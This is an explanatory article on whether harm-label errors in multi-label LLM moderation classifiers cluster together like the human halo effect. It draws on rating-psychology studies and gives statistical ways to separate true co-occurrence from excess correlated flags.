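# Correlated over-flagging and halo effects across labels in multi-label LLM classifiers

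## What does it mean for a classifier's harm labels to move together?

Content moderation means checking posts, messages and images against rules about what a platform or product allows. Companies increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, for part of this work. The rules are usually grouped into harm categories, such as hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, and a post can fall into several at once. A multi-label classifier decides whether each category applies to the post.

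A classifier's mistakes can cluster across labels. For example, a model that wrongly flags a harmless post for hate may also flag it for violence and harassment. Correlated over-flagging means that wrong flags on several labels occur together on the same item more often than they would if the errors were independent. Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people, called the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every separate rating.

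### One post, five categories

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free moderation service, includes harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content among its categories. The post "Chess players are vermin. The next one who beats me online gets his fingers broken." is harassment, which the guide defines as harassing language towards any target. On a fair reading it is also violence, since that category covers physical injury. It is not hate, because that category requires a target such as a race, a religion or a disability group, and the guide classes abuse of groups such as chess players as harassment instead. Self-harm and sexual content do not apply.

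The correct answer is therefore yes, no, yes, no, no. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) write such an answer as a row of ones and zeros with one digit per category, which here gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Five categories allow 32 different rows.

Two of the labels correctly apply together, so joint labels are not in themselves an error. Some categories overlap by definition. For example, OpenAI's "hate/threatening" is hate that also includes violence or serious harm. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about US elections, 59.62% of posts carry at least one harm label and 22.20% carry at least two. The error would be for a classifier to add extra labels because the post is nasty in general, answering 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Separating true co-occurrence from the excess a classifier adds requires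 its own statistical analysis.

### Four ways to get labels out of a model

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta LLM trained to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen codes, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for code interpreter abuse, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. A typical answer is "unsafe" followed by "S1,S2". The more recent NVIDIA model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict, but lists the categories only if the operator turns that option on. When there is a list, a category missing from it counts as a "no". These models generate each code after the verdict and any earlier codes, so the labels are not separate decisions. A plain list also gives no confidence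 score for each category.

A second design asks the model for a yes or no, or a score, for every category in one structured answer. Any general LLM can do this if the prompt contains all the policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open-weight models that label text under any written policy the user supplies, and one of its tests gave them several policies at once. This design and the list design are both forms of joint scoring, in which one model call covers all the labels.

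Separate scoring makes one model call per category. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of Google moderation models, the prompt holds a single policy, such as the one on hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". At the default settings, the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Llama Guard can do the same when its prompt lists only one category. In March 2026, OpenAI released teen-safety policies for six kinds of risk, including graphic violence and age-restricted goods, written as prompts that developers can use directly. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) set up separate detectors for toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, as well as prompts that covered all three. The drawback of separate scoring is the number of calls, which is five for the chess post and higher for schemes with more categories.

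The last design produces no written answers. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took a GPT model and replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks called heads, one for each harm category. Each head outputs one number. The OpenAI team found that eight heads avoided interference between categories better than a single network with eight outputs. But the heads still share the rest of the model. When the team searched an early version for failures, it found that texts containing words such as "black" scored high for both hate and violence. The team gave "I hate black cats!" as an example of a sentence that should not count as hate.

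An answer's format does not show which design produced it. OpenAI's moderation service returns a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. That output looks like the second design's, but the 2022 model behind the service used heads.

### Counting mistakes

Three standard measures describe how a classifier performs on a single category, such as hate. The false-positive rate is the share of posts without hate that the classifier flags for hate. Recall is the share of hateful posts that it flags. Precision is the share of its hate flags that are correct.

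A classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, because most harms are rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic, Markov and colleagues found hate in 0.17% of items. Suppose a classifier has a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall on such traffic. Out of 100,000 items, it would catch 153 of the 170 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 4,990 others, so its precision would be 3%. Accuracy isn't a useful measure here either, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.83% of the time.

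Classifiers also differ in whether they tend to over-flag or under-flag. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLM moderators, found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), a study of brand safety, found a milder trade-off, with Google's Gemini models having higher recall but lower precision than OpenAI's GPT-4o models.

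Multi-label results depend on which posts count as negatives. The chess post is a negative example for hate, and a hard one, because it is abusive. Inan and colleagues distinguish two ways of scoring a category. In "1-vs-all", every post without hate counts as a negative, including posts with other harms. In "1-vs-benign", only harmless posts count as negatives, which leaves out the posts on which one harm might set off the label for another. They warn that this second method can make results look too good.

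That effect can be large. Google's ShieldGemma team found that an older model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, also marked 76% of the hate speech items in the team's test data as harassment. The test set had 895 hate items, but human raters had found more than one harm in only 141 items overall. Even if all 141 combined hate with harassment, the true overlap would be about 16% of the hate items. A 1-vs-benign score for harassment would not have counted these false harassment flags.

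### Flagging too often, and flagging together

A classifier's errors are correlated across harm labels when its wrong flags for different labels tend to fall on the same posts. Over-flagging refers to how many wrong flags the classifier raises. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave a harmless post with several labels.

A classifier with an 85% false-positive rate on each of five categories would give 44% of harmless posts all five wrong labels even if its errors were independent. The 85% figure comes from *Safety-Flag*, which measured it on harmless content overall, not label by label. With a 5% false-positive rate on each category, independent errors would put all five labels on only about three in ten million harmless posts. A harmless post with all five labels is therefore weak evidence of correlation in the first classifier and very strong evidence in the second.

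The 5% case is worth working through. Let each of five categories have a 5% false-positive rate, and look only at harmless posts. If the errors are independent, a post escapes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, and the other 22.6% get at least one wrong flag. If the errors coincide fully, the same 5% of posts attract every wrong flag and the remaining 95% get none. Out of 10,000 harmless posts:

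| Wrong flags on a post | Posts, independent errors | Posts, fully coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,738 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 2,036 | 0 |
| 2 | 214 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | 0 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 500 |
| All wrong flags together | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Both columns average 0.25 wrong labels per post. Each category also has 500 wrong flags in both columns, so no statistic computed on one label at a time can distinguish them. The columns differ only in how often wrong flags fall on the same post. A post wrongly flagged for hate has a 5% chance of also being wrongly flagged for violence in the first column and a 100% chance in the second. Real classifiers presumably fall somewhere between.

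The difference between independent and coinciding errors grows with the number of labels. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the 25 harm categories of the game platform Roblox. If each label wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, independent errors would put at least one wrong flag on 72% of those posts. Fully coinciding errors would affect only 5%, but each affected post would get all 25 wrong flags.

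Published evaluations often don't report whether errors on different labels occur together. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, for each of thirteen categories. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Two models with identical scores could have entirely different patterns of joint error.

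Exact-match accuracy comes closer to showing whether errors coincide, because it counts an answer as right only when every label is right. In the worked example, it would be 77.4% on harmless posts if the errors were independent and 95% if they coincided. OpenAI used this measure when it tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once, and the larger model scored 46.3%. OpenAI did not publish the accuracy on each policy alongside that score, so it is unclear from the score whether the errors tended to coincide.

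### Where the pattern matters

Whether errors coincide matters most when a system adds up flags. Suppose a platform treats three or more flags as a sign of severe abuse and suspends the account. If the errors were independent, about 12 of the 10,000 harmless posts would reach three flags. If they coincided, 500 would, roughly forty times as many, even though the classifier's error rates are the same in both cases.

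Whether errors coincide also matters when posts are routed to human reviewers. OpenAI's guide suggests using the category results for logging, audit trails and human-review queues. If each category has its own team of specialists, every team receives 500 harmless posts whether or not the errors coincide, but when they do, all five teams receive the same 500. The platform then pays for 2,500 reviews where 500 would be enough, unless the system lets one reviewer clear a post for every team. The waste is not trivial, since *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of when to pass an LLM's moderation decision to a person, sets the cost of one human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error that nobody catches. Agreement between labels can also mislead a reviewer, because five flags look like five pieces of evidence when they may all come from one misread word.

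Category statistics are also distorted, though less visibly. Independent and coinciding errors inflate the total for each harm equally, but coinciding errors inflate the overlaps much more. In 10,000 harmless posts, independent errors would wrongly flag 25 posts for both harms in any given pair, such as hate and self-harm, while coinciding errors would wrongly flag 500. A researcher who read those counts as facts about users would mistake the classifier's errors for a link between the harms.

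Whether harm labels move together matters much less for a single block-or-allow decision. Inan and colleagues and the ShieldGemma team both reduce several category scores to one by taking the highest, so the lower scores don't affect the result. An operator then needs only the share of harmless posts that get any flag, and can measure that directly, whether it is nearer 5% or 22.6%. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) evaluated five safety classifiers by recording only whether each classified a prompt as harmful, ignoring the category. This was enough to show that two of them, both from IBM's Granite Guardian family, over-identified harm in safe prompts across ten languages.

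## What did research on human raters find about halo?

Psychologists have studied halo for more than a century, mostly in ratings of employees, soldiers, teachers and student essays. Edward Thorndike named it in his 1920 paper *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. In *Rating the Ratings*, a 1980 review of research on rating errors, Saal, Downey and Lahey call that paper one of the field's first landmarks.

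Thorndike first studied employees of two large companies, whose superiors had rated them on traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. Employees who scored well on one trait tended to score well on all of them. He then looked at ratings of army officers and found that the correlations between traits were "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

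Some of his other figures were higher. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1926 handbook, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated 0.51 with his ratings for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Eight judges rated the same men for general ability as officers and for flying, a much more specialized skill, and the two ratings correlated 0.67 on average.

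These figures look too high because a man's build is a poor guide to his intelligence. They also look too even, because intelligence ought to correlate much more closely with leadership than with physique, yet the two correlations differ by only 0.07 in the ratings from the cadets' judge. Thorndike explained that raters thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence their judgment of each trait. However, he had no independent measure of the men's traits, so his case rested on which correlations seemed plausible. Psychologists have long disputed whether ratings alone can establish a halo effect.

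An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the person the same. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, staged two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. Among 118 undergraduates, those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the tapes, but his accent and looks presumably did not. The students were unaware of the influence, and those who disliked him said that this had not affected their ratings of his attributes.

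Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak form of halo from a strong one, as Saal and colleagues explain. In the weak form, a rater's general opinion influences the rating of a trait when the evidence about that trait is ambiguous. In the strong form, it changes the rating even when the rater has enough information to judge the trait independently. In moderation, adding a hate label to an insult whose target is unclear would be the weak form. Adding one to the post that calls chess players vermin would be the strong form, because the post names its target.

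### Three possible causes

*Implications of Three Causal Models for the Measurement of Halo Error* (Fisicaro and Lance, 1990) compares three explanations of halo, including Thorndike's. Suppose a teacher scores an essay for content, organization, vocabulary and language use, and the vocabulary is excellent but everything else is average.

In the general impression model, the teacher's opinion of the whole essay influences every score. All four scores should then shift in the same direction, even on qualities that have little to do with one another. In the salient dimension model, one conspicuous quality influences the scores for the others, so the excellent vocabulary raises the other three scores, whatever the teacher thinks of the essay overall.

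In the inadequate discrimination model, the teacher doesn't properly distinguish some of the criteria. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, give fatigue and unfamiliarity with the scoring guidelines as possible reasons. The teacher might reward the good vocabulary again under language use without changing the content score. This model therefore predicts excess correlation mainly among criteria that are easy to confuse.

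Each model has a counterpart in an LLM moderator. With a general impression, the moderator would judge a post unsafe overall and then raise its score for every harm category. With a salient dimension, one striking feature, such as the threat to break fingers in the chess post, would lead the moderator to apply the violence label and then other labels too. With inadequate discrimination, the moderator would fail to tell two policies apart, such as those on hate and harassment.

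Research on human raters favours the general-impression model of halo, in which a rater's overall impression influences the specific ratings. This model had fitted best in an earlier comparison. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal Models of Halo Rater Error* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) then tried to create rating conditions that would favour each of the three models in turn. General-impression halo appeared even under the conditions designed to produce the other kinds. Lance and colleagues concluded that halo is a single phenomenon and that psychologists should define it as the influence of a general impression on specific ratings. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the result, since the other kinds could still occur under conditions they didn't try.

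It can also be hard to tell whether a halo comes from one salient trait or from a general impression. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* (1988), students who believed that a lecturer was warm rated him as more effective, sociable, humorous and humane, and as less irritable and ruthless, than students who believed he was cold. It made no difference whether his supposed subject was physical education or social psychology. The students' belief about his warmth seems to have affected all their other ratings, but the word "warm" may simply have given them a good opinion of him in general.

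### Is halo a habit of the rater?

If only some raters were prone to halo, an organization could identify them and retrain them or discount their scores. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, tested how stable a rater's halo is across occasions. A stability coefficient near 1 would mean that the raters who showed the most halo on one occasion also showed the most on the next.

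In Murphy and Anhalt's laboratory study, halo was moderately stable when raters judged the same people in the same recorded performances. The average stability coefficient was only 0.20 when raters saw different behaviour, and 0.18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. Halo on one occasion therefore explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in halo on another. Stability was also very low in real ratings of teachers, where the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester varied. Murphy and Anhalt concluded that halo is partly a property of the particular rating situation.

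Some studies of essay scoring seem to suggest, by contrast, that certain raters are consistently prone to halo. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing assessment*, Kim (2020) had 11 novice raters score second-language essays in three sessions, and two of the raters showed signs of halo in every session. But all three sessions used the same 30 essays, and Murphy and Anhalt also found moderate stability when the material stayed the same. Eckes and Jin used a statistical model that sorts raters into those with halo and those without, and in one of their two studies it identified three of 12 raters as possible cases. The model did not fit the data better than a simpler one without halo, and each rater had scored only about 30 essays, so it is unclear whether those three would stand out again on new essays.

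Murphy and Anhalt's result is a reason for caution about describing an LLM as "a model with strong halo" in general. If a model's halo depended on the material as much as people's does, halo measured on one set of posts would be a poor guide to halo on another.

### Criterion order and simultaneous rating

The layout of a rating form can affect how closely ratings of different traits agree. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 study by Stockford and Bissell, who reported that the correlation between two traits seemed to depend on how far apart they were on the form. Kim tested the order of criteria by having raters score content, organization, vocabulary and language use in that order, in reverse and in random order, with at least a week between sessions. The raters saw one criterion at a time and could not go back to change a score.

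More halo should mean a higher correlation between criteria and a smaller variance among each essay's four scores.

| Order of criteria | Average correlation between criteria | Average variance within an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Kim concluded that random order reduced halo somewhat, based partly on a separate statistical model in which raters distinguished the criteria more clearly. The proposed reason is that a score carries over to a similar criterion scored right after it, such as from content to organization in the standard order. The effect looks small, though, and the two measures in the table give different results. Halo is lowest with random order when measured by correlation, but lowest with the standard order when measured by variance.

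The novices differed much more from the four experienced teachers who had scored the essays beforehand. The teachers rated every essay on one criterion, then waited at least a week before rating the next. Their correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 and averaged 0.39, about half the novices' average. The difference also appeared between criteria that are less easily confused. Content or organization correlated with vocabulary or language use at 0.23 to 0.37 for the teachers and at 0.60 to 0.74 for the novices. This is more like what a general impression would produce than confusion between similar criteria.

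The comparison can't show how much the waiting helped, because the teachers also had far more experience. It does suggest that showing criteria one at a time isn't enough to keep one score from influencing another, since the novices also saw them one at a time but had just scored the same essay on another criterion.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of rating all the criteria together. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, scored 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered one criterion in one condition and all five in the other.

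When workers rated all five criteria at once, the average variance between a worker's scores for the same text fell by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404). The average score hardly changed, going from 3.643 to 3.638 for reviews and from 3.428 to 3.452 for profiles. Someone checking only the averages would have missed the drop in variance, much as someone checking only the false-positive rate of each harm category can't tell whether the errors coincide.

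Halo may not explain the whole drop. Workers in the combined task also gave more 3s and 4s, and the variance of their scores between texts fell by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. The drop across criteria was larger, which suggests that a preference for middling scores was not the only cause. But Ito and Kashima published the single-criterion tasks on different days, so ordinary changes in a worker's mood or standards could have spread those scores out. Workers also earned ten cents for five separate ratings but five cents for the combined task, which may have encouraged them to rush the combined task.

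### Remedies for human raters

These two studies give some support to the oldest advice, which is to rate everyone on one trait before starting the next. A stricter version gives each trait to a different rater. Eckes and Jin report that Lai and colleagues found signs of less halo with this arrangement in 2015, but also warned that it costs more and may leave some halo behind. Several raters can respond to the same feature of an essay in the same way, even if each scores only one criterion. Averaging, which Rugg recommended in 1922 to make ratings more accurate, would not remove these shared reactions either.

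Another approach is to change the rating form. A behaviourally anchored scale describes what a person at each level does, so raters have something more definite than "good" or "poor" to go by. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977, most of which compared rating formats or other treatments such as rater training, and found four different ways of measuring halo. Researchers could therefore test the same scale and reach different conclusions, just as Kim's two measures give different results for which order is best. This makes it hard to quantify how much anchored scales help.

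In a 1978 dissertation, King tried a forced-choice form. Such forms generally make raters choose between statements instead of scoring each trait. King's form reduced halo but did not eliminate it.

Training seems to reduce rating biases more in new raters than in experienced ones, who tend to keep their own beliefs about what good writing is, according to Kim's summary of the research. Kim's novices had both training and a scale with written descriptions at four of its seven points, and their correlations still averaged 0.74 or more. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't know how much higher the correlations would have been without training.

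Ito and Kashima tried to correct the ratings afterwards with a statistical model that allows for a worker's general impression of a text and for scores that cluster together. With six workers per review, the correlation between the estimates and the reference ratings of overall quality rose from 0.158 to 0.519. With five workers, the correlation for overall quality also rose, but the correlation for writing style fell from 0.516 to 0.332.

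Lower correlations between traits also don't necessarily mean more accurate ratings. Kim cites a 1989 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Murphy and Balzer, which found that halo was only weakly related to measures of accuracy. A general impression may do little harm if the aim is to rank people overall. It matters much more if the aim is to tell someone their strengths and weaknesses, or to tell a specialist team which rule a post has broken.

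### The horn effect

Halo usually suggests a good impression that raises every rating, but one bad trait can also lower every rating, which is called the horn effect. As early as 1926, *Procedures in employment psychology* noted that a judge who dislikes a person tends to rate that person low on all favourable abilities.

Over-flagging is more like the horn effect than the positive form of halo. A harm label is an unfavourable rating, so a bad impression of a post would raise its harm scores. A good impression would lower them, and a politely worded post with several real harms might get none of the labels it should. On a harmless post, a good impression doesn't show in yes-or-no labels, because the correct answers are already all "no". Tests on harmless posts can therefore detect the horn effect but not the positive form.

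Most human studies were not designed to separate the halo effect from the horn effect. Students' ratings of the cold instructor are often cited as an example of the horn effect, but Nisbett and Wilson compared only a warm version of the instructor with a cold one, so the difference between the two groups does not show how much warmth raised the ratings and how much coldness lowered them.

Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, use "negative halo error" for cases in which ratings are less correlated than the traits themselves. Several studies had reported such cases. Taken at face value, these reports mean that people sometimes exaggerate the differences between traits, so halo isn't an inevitable result of asking for several ratings.

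### Limits of the analogy

An LLM that gives similar scores on every criterion produces the same pattern as Thorndike's officers, but the cause may be different. Even with human raters, the pattern isn't enough to identify the cause. Eckes and Jin point out that a general impression, a salient feature and a failure to distinguish the criteria all lead to biased scores. Psychologists needed experiments to argue for one cause over the others, and those experiments studied how people judge other people.

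Some of the human causes have no obvious equivalent in a model. A crowd worker may hurry because the pay is low, and a teacher may be tired or remember last week's score. Models also work in ways that human raters don't. Llama Guard writes its overall verdict before it lists any categories, and OpenAI's 2022 classifier uses most of the same network for every category. Giving people time to forget, as the week between the teachers' sessions did, might not help a model whose errors come from the way it represents the text. To find the cause in a model, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and see how the labels change, as Nisbett and Wilson did when they changed the instructor's manner but kept the same instructor.

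## How can halo be told apart from harms that really occur together?

Threats are usually harassment too, so a good classifier should often apply both labels to the same post. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are harassment, 50 of those are also threats, and no other posts are threats. A classifier that got every label right would produce harassment and threat labels with a correlation of 0.69. All of that correlation comes from harms that really occur together, so a high correlation between a model's labels is not evidence of halo on its own.

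Psychologists, who face the same problem with human ratings, call the correlation between the traits themselves true halo and the excess that a rater adds illusory halo. The two are easy to separate only when the traits are unrelated. *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* (Michela, 2022) describes a study in which Serra and McNeely asked students how likely it was that their instructor had a pet tiger, or tears with magical healing powers, along with the usual teaching questions. Answers to such questions correlated 0.23 with the students' overall rating of the instructor. Some students may have been joking, but the correlation is very unlikely to reflect a real link between these traits and good teaching.

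A team testing a moderator could use the same idea by adding a category that plainly cannot apply to any of the test posts. Real harm categories are rarely so unrelated, so researchers have looked for other ways to measure the excess.

### The dispute over halo measures

Saal and colleagues' review describes four measures of halo. Some researchers calculated correlations between traits, and others looked for a single factor behind all the ratings. Others measured how much one person's ratings varied from trait to trait, or tested whether certain raters favoured certain people.

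Measures of halo can contradict one another, as Kim's two measures can. *Comments on the Measurement of Halo* (Fisicaro and Vance, 1994) describes the two most common measures as the correlation between ratings and the variation within a person's ratings, and notes that Pulakos, Schmitt and Ostroff had argued for the correlation. Suppose a classifier gives three posts hate scores of 1, 2 and 3 and violence scores of 5, 6 and 7. The scores are perfectly correlated, which suggests strong halo, but each post's two scores are four points apart, which suggests very little.

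Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that researchers had no agreed definition of halo, and no systematic link between their definitions and the measures they used. The measures were not strongly related to one another or to the accuracy of the ratings. Balzer and Sulsky suggested that halo might be more useful for studying how raters think than for judging how good their ratings are.

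In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research. They argued that most of what psychologists had believed about halo was wrong or doubtful, including that it was common and that it did harm. They also thought researchers had no good way to separate true from illusory halo. Eckes and Jin quote their conclusion that separating them is impossible "in most field settings".

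Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which the true correlation between the qualities to be rated varied widely. This variation had only a small effect on the correlation between the ratings, and raters overestimated the true correlation only when it was small. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the true correlation and the amount of halo error. A rater's general impression seemed to influence the ratings of all the traits about equally, however closely related the traits really were.

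Some studies found ratings that were less correlated than the traits themselves, the "negative halo" mentioned earlier. Lance and colleagues reanalysed two such data sets, including Murphy and Reynolds's. Their results supported the explanation that inaccurate ratings weaken every correlation, so raters with ordinary, positive halo can still produce correlations that are too low.

In a simplified example, a rater's score for each of two traits is the sum of the person's true level, random error, and a general impression that is the same for both traits. These three parts have equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another. If the true levels correlate at r, the scores correlate at r/2 without the general impression and at (r + 1)/3 with it.

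| True correlation | Ratings with random error only | Ratings with random error and a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the last row, a researcher would compare the observed correlation of 0.60 with the true correlation of 0.80 and report negative halo, even though the general impression raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.60. The example also fits the other findings. The general impression is equally strong in every row, but as the true correlation rises from 0 to 0.80, the observed correlation rises only from 0.33 to 0.60, and it exceeds the true one only when the true one is below 0.50.

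An inaccurate moderator could therefore have halo even if its labels were no more correlated than the true ones. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives an example from a different task. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known. Zhu calculated KR-20, a statistic that rises as the yes-or-no verdicts on the same answer become more correlated. It was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, which seems to rule out halo.

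When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the model's own error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The model's real errors must therefore have been clustered in a way that raised KR-20. Halo is only one possible reason, because the errors also clustered by question, with five of the 130 checklist items accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu argues more broadly that researchers cannot separate the judge's influence from the material's using statistics from one judge and one prompt. They need either correct labels or several versions of the prompt.

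### Correlating the errors

Researchers who have correct labels can measure the correlation between the classifier's errors instead of between the labels it assigns. Suppose 1,000 posts violate neither the hate policy nor the violence policy, but the classifier wrongly flags 100 for hate and 100 for violence. If the errors were independent, about 10 posts would get both flags. If 60 do, the errors are correlated, and harms that really occur together can't be the reason, because none of these posts violates either policy.

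| | Wrongly flagged for violence | Not flagged for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged for hate | 60 | 40 |
| Not flagged for hate | 40 | 860 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. If a posts have both flags, b have only the hate flag, c have only the violence flag and d have neither, then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here phi is (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 900), or 0.56. It would be 0 if the errors were independent and 1 if they always occurred together. True co-occurrence can't explain the result, because all 1,000 posts have the same true labels. In statistical terms, this phi is conditional on the true labels.

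A hate flag on a hateful post is correct, so such a post can't be a false positive for both hate and violence. Researchers can instead check whether the classifier wrongly flags violence more often on hateful posts than on harmless ones.

Phi's maximum possible value falls when one category has many more false positives than the other. If the classifier wrongly flagged 100 posts for hate but only 20 for violence, phi could not exceed 0.43, even if all 20 violence flags fell on posts with a hate flag. It therefore helps to report both the number of double flags and the number that independence predicts, which are 60 and 10 in the earlier example.

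A larger difficulty is that harmless posts differ in how harmful they look. A news report about a racist attack may contain slurs and describe injuries without breaking any rule. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 posts look harmful in this way, and that the classifier wrongly flags 40% of them for hate and 40% for violence. On the other 800 posts, it wrongly flags 2.5% for each. Within each group, hate errors and violence errors are independent.

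Each category still has 100 wrong flags, 80 from the harmful-looking posts and 20 from the rest. The expected number of double flags is 32 in the first group (16% of 200) and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 32.5. Phi is already 0.25, although neither label has influenced the other, because the harmful-looking posts are more likely to receive each wrong flag.

Differences between posts could produce any positive value of phi, including the original 0.56. For example, if the classifier flagged about 167 posts at a rate of 60% per category and never flagged the others, independent errors would produce 100 wrong flags for each category and 60 double flags. A researcher could compare only posts that look equally harmful, for example by grouping them by whether they contain slurs, but could not know whether the groups captured everything that misled the classifier.

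### Residual correlations

Another approach is to estimate a general level for each item from all its ratings and then see what is left over. Many-facet Rasch measurement is a family of statistical models that place the quality of each item, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each criterion on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model to human and LLM ratings of summaries, using this equation:

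ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a summary the score c + 1 rather than c. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on that criterion, and τ is the difficulty of moving up from c to c + 1.

In moderation, θ would be how harmful a post seems overall, and ρ would be the classifier's reluctance to flag. Suppose θ is 0 for a post and the other three terms add up to 1.5. The probability of a flag is then 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%. To get a standardized residual, researchers subtract this expected value from the actual label (1 for a flag, 0 for none) and divide by the standard deviation, which is 0.39 here. A flag gives a residual of 2.1, and no flag gives −0.5.

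The residual correlation between hate and violence is the correlation between their residuals across many posts. It is positive when the classifier gives both labels more often than expected on the same posts.

This method can miss halo. If every rater forms the same general impression of a post, that impression becomes part of θ and disappears from the residuals. The method can also mistake real links for halo, because a single number for each post can't capture the fact that hate and harassment have more in common with each other than with self-harm. The residuals also depend on which raters the model includes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found average residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 for human essay raters when the model included only people, but 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters when it also included LLMs.

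Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, extended the model to look for halo in individual raters. Eckes and Jin used this version in the exam studies described earlier. In the same notation, with k for the score, it is:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − (1 − x)(δ + τ) − x(δ* + τ*) − ρ

For a normal rater, x is 0 and each criterion keeps its own difficulty. For a halo rater, x is 1 and all the criteria share one difficulty, δ*, and one set of steps, τ*. Similar scores are evidence of halo only when the criteria differ in difficulty. In one of the two exam studies, high scores were easiest to get for structure and hardest for description, so a rater who scored them alike was probably ignoring the difference. If two criteria are equally hard, a careful rater would also give them similar scores.

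Jin and Chiu classified more than 99% of raters correctly in simulations, but their results from exam data were much less clear. In the study with three criteria, only one of 18 raters had an estimated x above 0.5, and that estimate of 0.74 had a standard error of 0.44. Allowing for halo changed an examinee's rank by about one place on average in both studies. The criteria were similar in difficulty, which would have made halo raters hard to identify.

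Eckes and Jin argue that the model overturns the claim that true and illusory halo are inseparable in field settings. That seems too strong, because the model detects only one form of halo, in which raters ignore differences in difficulty. A moderator might flag harassment much more often than self-harm, as it should, but still raise both scores whenever a post is ugly. The model would probably classify that moderator as normal. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends the approach with data on how long raters take.

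### A separate rater for each trait

Changing the rating procedure gives more direct evidence. *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2015) compared people who scored every trait of an essay with people who scored only one. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers give the details in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (2012), their earlier report for the education company Pearson.

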